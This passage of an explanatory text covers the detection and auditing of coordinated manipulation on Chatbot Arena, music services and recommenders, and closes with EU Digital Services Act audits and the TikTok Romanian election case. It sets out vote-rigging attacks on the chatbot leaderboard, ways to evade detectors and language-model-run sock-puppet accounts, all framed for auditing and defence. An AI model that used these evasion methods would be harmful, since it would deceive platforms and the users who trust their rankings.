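The last row follows from the formula, because the threshold is always above 2j and a vote with a p-value above 1/e (about 0.37) adds less than 2 to the score. Someone who always votes for a chatbot that wins 40% of its comparisons against each rival will therefore never trigger the test. Votes for the first chatbot in a pair have a p-value of 1 and add nothing, so the auditor should also run the test with the order reversed.

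Counting votes for one chatbot works better against this attacker. The chance that a genuine voter prefers the 40% chatbot n times in a row is 0.4ⁿ. Even if the auditor checks 90,000 accounts against each of 50 chatbots and allows only a 5% chance of any false alarm across all the checks, 20 such votes in a row are enough to flag an account. But by January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, so most accounts have too few votes for either test.

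Chiang and colleagues tried their test on 25 users they had identified by hand as anomalous, because their prompts were repetitive or meaningless, and 25 apparently normal users with at least 50 votes each. At α = 0.1, the test flagged 14 users, of whom 13 were anomalous. The paper calls this a 90% true positive rate, but 13 out of 14 is the precision, the share of flagged users who were anomalous. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of anomalous users who were flagged, which was 13 out of 25, or 52%. The anomalous users seem to have been careless rather than trying to promote a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence of how well the test detects attackers.

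The precision would be much lower on a real site, where anomalous users are rarer. The test flagged one of the 25 normal users, or 4%. If ten of 1,000 accounts were anomalous, the test would flag about five of them along with 40 normal ones. The actual false alarm rate could be as high as 20%, because the trial included only 25 normal users.

*SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar voting site for answers to scientific questions, uses the same test. Chiang and colleagues suggest that e-values would make the test more rigorous, but the versions they tried had little power.

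### Rigging a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena turns its votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score ξ and estimates the probability that A beats B as

1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

An attacker who wants to promote one chatbot must first recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) sent the same prompts to 22 chatbots and trained a simple classifier on the words in their answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most chatbots. Starting from about 1.7 million real votes, they then simulated an attacker who votes for the target whenever the classifier recognises it and otherwise does not vote.

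| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because the target appears in only about one comparison in 65, so the site can make the attack expensive by restricting prompts. Huang and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about $440 without defences, nearly all of it for training the classifier. If each account could submit only 50 prompts, moving from fifth to first place would take 4,120 accounts. If the site rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would have to train a new classifier for each prompt at about $2.20 each, and the same move would cost roughly $450,000.

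*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. The Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other chatbots can also help the target, for example by making the chatbot just above it lose. The attacker identifies every chatbot and uses every vote. In simulations with 20,000 false votes and known identities, this raised targets by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who used only the target's own comparisons. In one simulation, the target rose five or six places without appearing in any comparison, so an auditor who examined only the target's records would have found nothing wrong.

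Min and colleagues also tested three defences:

- **Suspending repetitive accounts.** The site ignores an account's next 200 votes if it has made the same choice 100 times in a row. This removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstains whenever the target is absent, but choosing at random instead evades it.
- **Testing each account's votes against normal voting.** A likelihood test proposed by Huang and colleagues caught one version of the new attack until the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally. Detection then fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. Another version was already hard to detect.
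- **Discarding surprising votes.** The site ignores a vote if the losing chatbot had been expected to win with a probability above some limit. Even with the limit at 70%, the attack still gained six or seven places. This filter also discards honest votes for the weaker chatbot, which would make it look even weaker.

Huang and colleagues suggest a way to catch attackers who imitate normal voters by voting in line with the public ranking. The site publishes slightly altered scores and treats accounts as suspicious if their votes fit the altered scores better than the true ones. Larger alterations make attackers easier to detect but make the public ranking less accurate.

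When Huang and colleagues published, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking, and it was adding login and another check for bots. The existing checks were not hard to pass. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (December 2024) describes a program that submitted 100 prompts to the live site and cast a vote.

Later work has found attacks that need no false votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studied such attacks using about 100,000 votes on 55 chatbots. Adding ten copies of a chatbot that usually loses to the target but beats the target's rivals raised some targets by up to 15 places. An attacker can also submit prompts only in a language that the target handles well, then vote honestly. Combining such methods with false votes raised a chatbot by up to 45 places. A test that compares voters with the crowd can't distinguish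 an attacker who submits prompts only in Amharic from an ordinary user who speaks Amharic.

The auditor can use the method in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) to find a small set of votes whose removal would change the top of the ranking. These votes are worth investigating first, although an influential vote can be honest.

### Comparing accounts with one another

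An attacker can evade per-account tests by using each account only a few times. Suppose 50 accounts each vote twice for a chatbot that normally wins 40% of its comparisons. A genuine voter would do the same 16% of the time. But together the accounts have cast all 100 of their votes for the target. The auditor would expect about 40, so the excess is 12 standard deviations.

The auditor has to group accounts using information other than their votes for the target, such as sign-up times, payment cards or activity on other items. If the auditor grouped accounts by those votes, any chatbot would appear to have a group of loyal supporters.

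Shared items can be strong evidence that accounts are acting together. If 100,000 accounts on a music service each play 20 different songs, chosen at random from 10,000, the chance that even one of the roughly five billion pairs of accounts shares six or more songs is only about one in 200. But real listeners prefer hits. If half of each account's songs come from the same 100 hits, about 190,000 pairs will share at least six songs by chance. The auditor therefore has to give popular songs less weight.

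Timing narrows the search further. If two accounts play the same song at independent, random times in a month, the chance that they do so within an hour of each other is about one in 360. *CopyCatch*, which Beutel and colleagues published in 2013, uses this to find false "likes" on Facebook. It looks for groups of accounts that liked many of the same pages, with the likes for each page close together in time. *SynchroTrap*, by Qiang Cao and colleagues (2014), measures similarity between pairs of accounts as

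matching actions / all distinct actions of the two accounts,

where two actions match if they have the same target and occur at about the same time. It then links similar accounts into groups. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it found more than two million malicious accounts. Staff could check a sample of those to estimate precision, but nobody knows how many malicious accounts it missed, so its recall is unknown.

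*FRAUDAR*, by Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), ignores timing and searches for dense blocks in the graph that connects accounts to items. In its simplest form, the density of a block is

number of connections / (number of accounts + number of items).

If 200 fake accounts review 200 products and make half of all the possible connections, the density is 20,000 connections divided by 400 accounts and products, or 50. Adding reviews of popular products outside the block makes the accounts look more normal but doesn't reduce the density inside it. FRAUDAR also gives connections to popular items less weight. It starts with the whole graph, repeatedly removes the least suspicious account or item, and keeps the densest block it encounters. This block is guaranteed to have at least half the maximum density. On a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion connections, FRAUDAR found a block of more than 4,000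 accounts. Most had posted messages showing that they used services that sell followers. These messages were independent evidence because FRAUDAR had not used them.

Spreading the activity weakens all of these tests, though not equally. The same 20,000 false reviews spread over 2,000 accounts and 2,000 products have a density of 5, which is lower than the overall density of about 6 on a site with a million accounts, 10,000 products and six million genuine reviews. An attacker can also arrange 993 accounts and 993 songs so that each account plays 32 songs and no two accounts share more than one. The test for shared songs would find nothing, but the density would be 16.

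An attacker with only one item to promote can evade both tests. If 1,000 accounts each review only that item, there are 1,000 connections among 1,001 accounts and items, a density just below 1. Promoting more items this way requires new accounts for each one, which is expensive. Sellers of fake likes reuse their accounts for many customers, which creates the shared activity that CopyCatch and FRAUDAR are designed to detect.

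#### Fake profiles in recommenders

Some recommenders predict what a user will like from the ratings of similar users. To influence these predictions, a fake account needs a profile of ratings that resembles a genuine user's, plus a high rating for the target item. Detectors look for profiles whose ratings differ from the average on items with few ratings, or profiles that resemble one another too closely. An attacker can weaken these signals by copying parts of genuine profiles and varying the choice of items.

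Researchers usually test such detectors by planting fake profiles in real data, and the number they plant strongly affects the reported precision. Suppose a detector finds 95% of fake profiles and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. In a standard MovieLens dataset of 943 users, if the researchers plant 47 fakes, it flags about 45 of them and 19 genuine users, a precision of 70%. If they plant five, precision falls to about 20%, even though the detector's error rates are the same. The measured recall also applies only to the kinds of fake profile that the researchers thought to plant.

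### The case of Michael Smith

A recent criminal case shows how well spreading can work. Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, uploaded songs to Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, used bots to play them, and collected the royalties. According to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026), prosecutors said the scheme ran from 2017 to 2024 and that an AI music company helped supply hundreds of thousands of songs.

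In an October 2018 email quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*, Smith asked for "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". He also hid the connections between accounts. Complete Music Update describes 52 cloud accounts, each running 20 bot accounts that logged in through different private networks. Smith paid with debit cards issued under false names.

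NDTV Profit's *The $8 Million Beat* reports that he ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. In April 2023, his songs got 80.9 million plays from YouTube Music family plans, while Taylor Swift's entire catalogue got 9.3 million. If he had 200,000 songs on the service, each got only about 400 plays that month, or 13 a day. The accounts would have been easier to spot, because even if all 10,000 were on YouTube Music, they averaged about 270 plays a day each, or more than 13 hours of listening at three minutes a song. Grouping the songs by who collected the royalties might have revealed even more.

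Smith could spread his plays over many songs because he earned money from each one and didn't need a hit. An attacker who wants a bandit system to promote one song can spread the activity over more accounts, but not over more songs.

When Smith was arrested, the authorities put the royalties at over $10 million (Neumeister, 2024). He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October 2026, a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and he must pay back almost $8.1 million.

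### Accounts run by language models

Smith used AI to make the songs, but his listeners were ordinary bots. A language model can also run the accounts. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich disclosed that they had used accounts on a Reddit debating forum to post comments written by language models, without telling the forum's users. The experiment tested persuasion rather than ranking manipulation, but it showed that such accounts can take part in ordinary discussions.

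An attacker who used a language model to write prompts on a voting site would avoid some of the signs that detectors now rely on. Chiang and colleagues identified their anomalous users by prompts such as "hi" repeated 100 times, but a language model can write a different, sensible prompt for every vote. Rejecting repeated prompts may also add less to the attacker's costs than Huang and colleagues estimated, because an attacker with a classifier that works on new prompts doesn't need to train another for each one. Min and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 25 chatbots apart, and it was right about 79% of the time on prompts outside its training data.

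Methods of recognising chatbots are still improving, and *InterPol* (2026) reports simulations in which a better method reduces the number of prompts an attacker needs. The accounts must still influence the ranking, so the auditor can look at what their votes have in common. However, in the attack by Min and colleagues, the votes need not include the target.

### Genuine groups and false accusations

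Fans and campaigners also act together. A fan club may ask its members to play a new song at midnight, and a charity may ask its supporters to vote for it in the same hour. Group tests will find them because their activity is coordinated. Whether it counts as manipulation depends on the site's rules, which may allow organised support from real people but forbid one person from running a thousand accounts. Synchronised plays aren't enough to tell these cases apart, but shared payment cards or accounts that play music around the clock might help.

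Unconnected people can look like a group. The test by Chiang and colleagues identifies users by internet address, which everyone at a university or company may share. If their tastes differ from other users', their combined votes can look like those of one very persistent attacker.

Testing many accounts makes false accusations hard to avoid. A test with a 1% false alarm rate will flag about 900 of 90,000 genuine accounts. Auditors rarely know which accounts are genuine, but they can estimate the error rate in several ways.

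Analysts can shuffle the data, keeping each account's number of plays and each song's popularity but changing who played what. If the detector finds 40 groups in the real data and an average of two in the shuffled data, chance probably explains about two of the 40. The other 38 may include fan clubs, because shuffling removes the patterns created by shared tastes as well as those created by coordination. Shuffling only among accounts with the same language, region and hours of activity preserves some of these innocent similarities.

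Staff can also review a random sample of flagged accounts. If 10 out of 200 are genuine, the estimated share of false accusations is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 9%. But reviewers who see only the evidence that triggered the alarm may repeat the detector's mistake. Evidence the detector didn't have, such as the Twitter messages Hooi and colleagues used, is a better check. Successful appeals reveal some other errors, but many wrongly accused people never appeal.

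Finally, the auditor can run the detector on groups known to be genuine, such as fan clubs whose members have proved their identities. If it flags none of 60 clubs, its false alarm rate for similar clubs could still be as high as 5%. It may wrongly flag less organised fans, or campaigners who prefer to stay anonymous, more often.

The right response depends on how strong the evidence is. *InterPol* warns that identifying which chatbot wrote an answer should never be the only evidence for punishing someone. A site can give suspicious votes less weight in its ranking, which does little harm to a genuine fan, and suspend accounts only when it has independent evidence that one person controls them.

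## Auditing a deployed recommender for coordinated manipulation

An audit of a working recommender combines many of these tests, and the order of the steps matters. If an auditor searches a log for odd-looking items and then tests them on the same data, many will look suspicious by chance. For example, an auditor might be examining a video service with 100,000 videos, where someone may have paid for false views.

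### From the claim to the report

The auditor starts by writing down the exact claim to be tested. "Someone manipulated the recommender" could mean that false accounts watched certain videos, that their views changed what other people saw, or that the company did too little to prevent it. Each claim needs different evidence. The auditor can use a log to test a claim such as "Between 1 September and 30 November, accounts under common direction added views to at least one of these 100,000 videos." To find out whether those views changed the recommendations, someone usually has to rerun the learner without the suspect records, which requires access to the learning rule.

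The auditor also chooses the tests and their false alarm rates before seeing the data. To keep the total at 5%, the auditor could allow 3% across all video tests and 2% across all account tests. The claim should also name the reward. According to ČT24's Czech news report *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, the European Commission provisionally found in November 2026 that TikTok's main feed gives more weight to how long people watch than to their requests to see less of something. On a feed like that, an auditor who tested only likes could miss an attack on watch time.

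Next, the auditor asks the company to stop deletions, because companies routinely delete false accounts and the evidence can disappear with them. The auditor then copies the log and deposits a cryptographic hash of the copy with a third party. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any later change to the file produces a different code. The hash doesn't show whether the log was genuine when the auditor received it. Regulators can force a company to preserve data. On 5 December 2024, Reuters reported, the Commission ordered TikTok to freeze data linked to the Romanian elections, eleven days after the first round of voting. Such an order can't recover data the company has already deleted.

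The auditor then matches rewards to serving records and compares choices with their logged probabilities. These checks come before any test of the rewards because lost or duplicated rows can look like a change in an article's or video's popularity. Unmatched records may come from an attack, so the auditor sets them aside and counts them for each video instead of deleting them.

The next step is to test individual videos and accounts. Grouping items by who profits from them can also help. *ViceROI*, a system for finding false clicks on search adverts, rests on the idea that click fraud is a business and has to earn more than honest publishing to make up for the risk of getting caught. It runs at an advertising network, which sees every click, and it reportedly caught at least six very different kinds of attack without any tuning. On the video service, an auditor could compare earnings per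 viewer across the people who collect the advertising money, even if each spreads false views over thousands of videos.

The auditor checks the suspects against trusted data and then writes the report. The report needs to include the procedure's false alarm rate if it claims manipulation, or its power (the probability of detecting an attack that is present) if it claims to have found none. The auditor can measure power by planting false views in a copy of the log, as with the erased clicks earlier. If the procedure finds 160 of 200 planted attacks, its power against attacks of that kind is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 85%.

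### Sources of trusted data

A company can choose a small share of its recommendations at random. On the news site, doing this for 1% of a million visits shows each of the ten articles about 1,000 times. If the ten have an average click rate of 4%, the site loses about 200 of the 60,000 clicks that the best article would have brought. The learner doesn't control how often an article appears in this sample, so ordinary fixed-sample tests apply. The sample also helps with drift that the learner causes by showing an article to a different audience. On the video service, though, 10,000 random displays would average only one for every ten videos, so the company would have to draw at random from a shortlist of suspected videos.

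Bots receive random recommendations too. If bots make 2% of the visits and click on the target every time they see it, a target with a true click rate of 5% will have a measured rate of 0.98 × 5% + 2% = 6.9% in the random sample, the same as in the rest of the traffic. An insider can also falsify the log rows for random traffic. Random traffic is therefore clean only if the company also knows who the visitors are and keeps a separate record of their clicks.

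A shop can use verified purchases instead of clicks, but they are much rarer. If 2% of the people who click go on to buy, 10,000 clicks produce 200 purchases, and the random error grows from about 1% of the count to about 7%. A dishonest seller can also buy their own goods through false accounts and get most of the money back. With a price of $20 and a commission of 15%, each false purchase costs the seller $3 plus postage, which is much more than a false click costs but may be less than advertising.

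A panel is a group of people with known identities who let software record what they see and do. Suppose 2,000 members each see a video once, and 100 of them click (5%). If the company's log shows 7%, the panel's rate is about four standard errors below the logged rate. People who volunteer may differ from other users, and they want payment and privacy. An attacker can enrol, and an insider who knows which accounts belong to the panel can leave their records alone while falsifying the rest, so the company should hide the list from the people who run the pipeline. A panel is most useful for verifying individual records in the log.

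#### Items that nobody should choose

Haddadi (2010), in *Fighting Online Click-Fraud Using Bluff Ads*, proposed another kind of trusted data for online advertising. A bluff ad contains text or pictures irrelevant to the person seeing it, so genuine users have little reason to click. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) describes how ad networks can send bluff ads to websites and look for an unusually high click rate.

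A recommender could show control items, which genuine users have little reason to click on. Suppose each account sees 20 of them, genuine users click on each one by accident 0.1% of the time, and a careless bot clicks on 20% of everything. A rule that flags accounts with two or more clicks on control items catches about 93% of these bots and flags only about 19 of 100,000 genuine accounts. But the rule misses a bot that clicks only on its target. An attacker can also use a language model to recognise nonsense items, so the control items have to look plausible, and then more genuine users will click on them.

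Control items take up space that could have held something useful. *Multimodal and Contrastive Learning for Click Fraud Detection* (2021) notes that bluff ads and similar defences raise the cost of fraud but may also make a site less pleasant to use.

Advertisers can measure how many clicks on a real advert are false by combining bluff ads with hurdles, such as a five-second wait or an extra click before the page opens. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 clicks directly and 100 of those visitors buy something. It sends another 10,000 through a hurdle, where 5,000 continue and 80 buy. If the hurdle stopped every bot, genuine visitors buy at a rate of 80/5,000, or 1.6%. At that rate, the 100 direct buyers imply 6,250 genuine visitors, so about 3,750 of the 10,000 direct clicks were false. Bots that get past the hurdle make this estimate too low, but a bluff ad with the same hurdle shows how many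 do. The estimate may also be too high, because keen buyers may put up with a hurdle that drives away other genuine visitors, and this error is harder to correct.

*Clicktok* (2019) uses bait to expose fraudulent apps that wait until the phone's owner is active before they click. The ad network sends a known pattern of clicks to the device to set these apps off. The paper reports a detection rate of 95% with at most 30 false alarms per million clicks. It also cites estimates that about 30% of clicks in ad networks are fraudulent, in which case nearly every alarm would be correct.

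### Testing 100,000 videos at once

Most alarms can be false if manipulation is rare, as with the anomalous voters on Chatbot Arena. Suppose someone has manipulated 50 of the video service's 100,000 videos, and the auditor's test has 80% power and a 1% false alarm rate. The test flags 40 of the manipulated videos and about 1,000 of the other 99,950, so less than 4% of its alarms are correct.

The auditor could require at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. The false alarm rate for each video could then be only one in two million. If the test scores are roughly normal and each attack shifts its video's score by the same amount, the test would find only about two of the 50 manipulated videos.

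A common compromise is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard procedure is the Benjamini-Hochberg method. For m videos and a target rate q, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

kth smallest p-value ≤ k·q/m,

and flags the k videos with the smallest p-values. With q = 10%, flagging 40 videos requires the 40th p-value to be at most 0.00004. About four of 100,000 clean videos would have p-values that small by chance, which is a tenth of 40.

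On the same data as before, this method would flag six or seven videos, about six of them manipulated. To get back to 80% power, the auditor needs about 2.3 times as many records per video. The method would then flag about 44 videos, 40 of them manipulated.

It is often less work to treat the 1,040 alarms as a shortlist and retest those videos on fresh data. A second test with the same error rates would keep 32 of the 40 manipulated videos and only about ten of the 1,000 clean ones. This works if the two tests' errors are independent, but a video that lost viewers for an innocent reason may fail both. A shortlist also makes verification much more practical. If each video needs 199 checked records, as in the earlier example of erased clicks, the auditor has to check about 207,000 records instead of nearly 20 million for the whole service.

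#### The same control with e-values

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent p-values and for some kinds of positive dependence. The p-values here may meet neither condition, because videos compete for the same places and a video that gains one takes it from another. To cover every kind of dependence, the auditor has to divide q by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/m, which is about 12 for 100,000 videos.

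E-values don't need this correction. The auditor sorts them from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which

kth largest e-value ≥ m/(k·q),

and flags those k videos. The proof is short. Each false alarm adds 1/k to the share of alarms that are false. A flagged video's e-value E is at least m/(k·q), so 1/k is at most q·E/m. The share of false alarms is therefore at most the sum of q·E/m over all the clean videos. Each clean video's e-value has an expected value of at most one, and there are at most m clean videos, so the expected share is at most q. The argument never uses the relation between one video's score and another's.

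Flagging 40 videos at q = 10% requires an e-value of at least 25,000 for each, compared with 20 for a single test at 5%. Because evidence from a good bet grows exponentially, the earlier bet that someone had halved a 6% click rate typically takes about 1,050 displays to reach 25,000, compared with 310 to reach 20. Conformal and pairwise bets need more wealth because their final wealth isn't a true e-value in a bandit log. Under Choe and Ramdas's conversion, the auditor's wealth has to peak at about six million to count as an e-value of 25,000.

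Neither method can distinguish attacks from drift. Both count an alarm as false if the video's rewards fit the clean model, such as a constant click rate, and limit the share of alarms that fall on such videos. If a tenth of the videos really became more or less popular, a sensitive test could flag 10,000 of them and still have few false alarms by this definition, even though at most 50 were manipulated.

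### Who can see what

The data that each kind of auditor can obtain limit the choice of tests:

| Auditor | What they can usually see | Tests they can run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Complete logs, selection probabilities, accounts, payments, the learner itself | All of them, including random traffic and secret control items | It may prefer not to find anything, and the attacker may be an employee |
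| An appointed auditor | Whatever the company supplies, plus interviews and the auditor's own trials | Most tests, on the supplied data | The company chooses and pays the auditor and prepares the data |
| An outside researcher | Public counts and posts, feeds of test accounts, panels, sometimes data the law entitles them to | Changes in public counts, public links between accounts, what the feed shows | Usually no selection probabilities, private account data or individual rewards |

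An appointed auditor should test whether the supplied data are complete. For example, the auditor can make 200 visits from ordinary devices, note every click, and look for those visits in the company's files. If the files omit 2% of all visits at random, the chance that all 200 appear is less than 2%. For the test to work, the company must not be able to recognise the auditor's visits.

#### What outsiders can do

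An outside researcher can set up test accounts, give each a fixed set of interests, and record what the recommender shows them. If 100 accounts each receive 200 recommendations a week, a video that makes up 0.1% of recommendations should appear about 20 times. Forty appearances the following week would be a large increase. Each feed depends on what its account has watched, so the 20,000 recommendations aren't independent, and the researcher should compare whole accounts instead of individual recommendations. An increase alone also doesn't establish manipulation, because the video may simply have become popular.

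Test accounts are better for experiments. A researcher can randomly assign half of them to watch a certain video to the end and the other half to skip it, then measure how much the two groups' feeds differ. This shows how strongly the feed reacts to its user's behaviour, but not whether anyone has exploited that. The test accounts also leave artificial records in the company's log, so researchers should use few of them and, where possible, experiment on their own videos.

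Researchers can run weaker versions of the tests of individual videos on public data. If a video has 10,000 views and 500 likes, and someone adds 300 false likes without any views, its like rate jumps from 5% to 8%. This rate is more informative than the number of likes alone, which also rises whenever the recommender shows the video to more people. Researchers should save the counts every hour, because companies may remove false likes later, and a sudden fall in a count can also be evidence. They can also look for groups in public records, as Hooi and colleagues did with the links between Twitter accounts.

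Outsiders can buy false engagement for their own posts and see whether the company catches it. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, has done this repeatedly. After its 2022 experiment, it reported large differences between platforms but only minor improvements at most of them. It speculated that EU regulation had done little to improve detection. Researchers rarely know which engagement is false, but here they do because they bought it. They can therefore estimate how much the company misses, though the estimate applies only to the sellers they bought from and does not measure false alarms.

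### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives each of these auditors a role. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

- **Manipulation risk.** Article 34 makes these companies assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including risks to elections. They have to consider how deliberate manipulation, false accounts and automated use affect those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find.
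- **Independent audits.** Article 37 makes them hire an independent auditor at least once a year. As DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains, an auditor whose opinion isn't fully positive also has to recommend improvements.
- **Data for researchers.** Article 40(12) entitles qualifying researchers to data that are already public on the platform. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to apply for non-public data through national regulators.

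The law doesn't require any particular test for manipulation or set a minimum statistical power. The European Commission's rules for the audits define evidence broadly enough to include databases and the auditor's own tests, so an auditor could run everything described above if the company supplied the data.

#### What the published audits report

Published DSA audits have mostly checked procedures. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), Albert reviewed all 19 reports from the first round. For Articles 34 and 35, the auditors largely checked whether companies had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Albert doesn't mention any auditor testing engagement records for manipulation or reporting such a test's error rates. The reports often describe their methods vaguely, so an auditor may still have run one.

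The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on these articles because the Commission was already investigating. An industry group of audit firms had recommended this. FTI Consulting, which audited X, ignored the recommendation and gave negative opinions, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommender affected the risks. X rejected FTI's advice and hired BDO for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating.

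KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round, with 23 services. KPMG audits some platforms itself, so it isn't a neutral observer. On Article 34(2), which covers manipulation, its figures are:

| Auditor's opinion | Share |
|---|---|
| Positive | 41% |
| Positive with comments | 36% |
| Negative | 5% |
| Unable to conclude | 18% |

Auditors often combined checks of the companies' procedures with tests of their own, but in many reports they didn't consistently state which method they had used for which duty. Readers therefore can't judge from a positive opinion how likely the auditor would have been to notice 50 manipulated videos. KPMG also found no negative opinions on recommender systems, but the opinions on these systems concern other articles, which require companies to explain their recommenders and offer a version without profiling.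 A recommender can meet both requirements even if bots are manipulating what it recommends.

The companies' own risk reports similarly lack measurements that outsiders could use to check whether the companies' countermeasures work. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which reviews what platforms wrote about elections and public debate, recommends that they publish such measurements.

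Researchers' access to platform data is still in dispute. The European Commission (2026) found that X had broken the rule on public data, and in December 2025 it fined the company €120 million for this and other breaches of transparency rules. According to ČT24, the Commission reached preliminary findings on TikTok's data access for researchers in October 2025. By 3 December 2026 it had found provisional breaches of the DSA in 20 cases and fined three companies, AliExpress, Temu and X, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

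### TikTok and the Romanian election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Dumitrescu reports in *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* that Romanian authorities sent the European Commission documents describing large disinformation campaigns on TikTok and bots that amplified them. On 6 December the constitutional court annulled the result, partly because of intelligence findings about Russian influence (Albert, 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*). The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December.

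SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) reports that the Commission's investigation covers TikTok's recommender and the risk that coordinated false accounts or automated use could exploit it, as well as TikTok's policy on political adverts and paid political content. TikTok said at the time that it had protected its platform during more than 150 elections and did not accept paid political adverts.

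The Commission has to decide whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced these risks. It could find a breach without proving that bots changed any recommendations, or conclude that TikTok took reasonable precautions even though an attack succeeded.

TikTok has reported 27,217 accounts operated through a seller of fake engagement, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). That number doesn't show how many views or likes the accounts added, or whether they caused the recommender to show any candidate more often. To estimate the effect on recommendations, investigators would need the frozen log and a way to rerun the recommender without those accounts. They would also need to know how many genuine accounts the detector had wrongly included.

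In October 2026, nearly two years after the case opened, a Commission spokesman said the investigation was still under way. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that the Commission was still analysing the Romanian documents and requesting information from TikTok, and was also using evidence from later elections elsewhere in Europe. The law sets no deadline for the investigation. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's provisional findings on TikTok's feed in November 2026 come from a separate investigation into harm to users' mental health.
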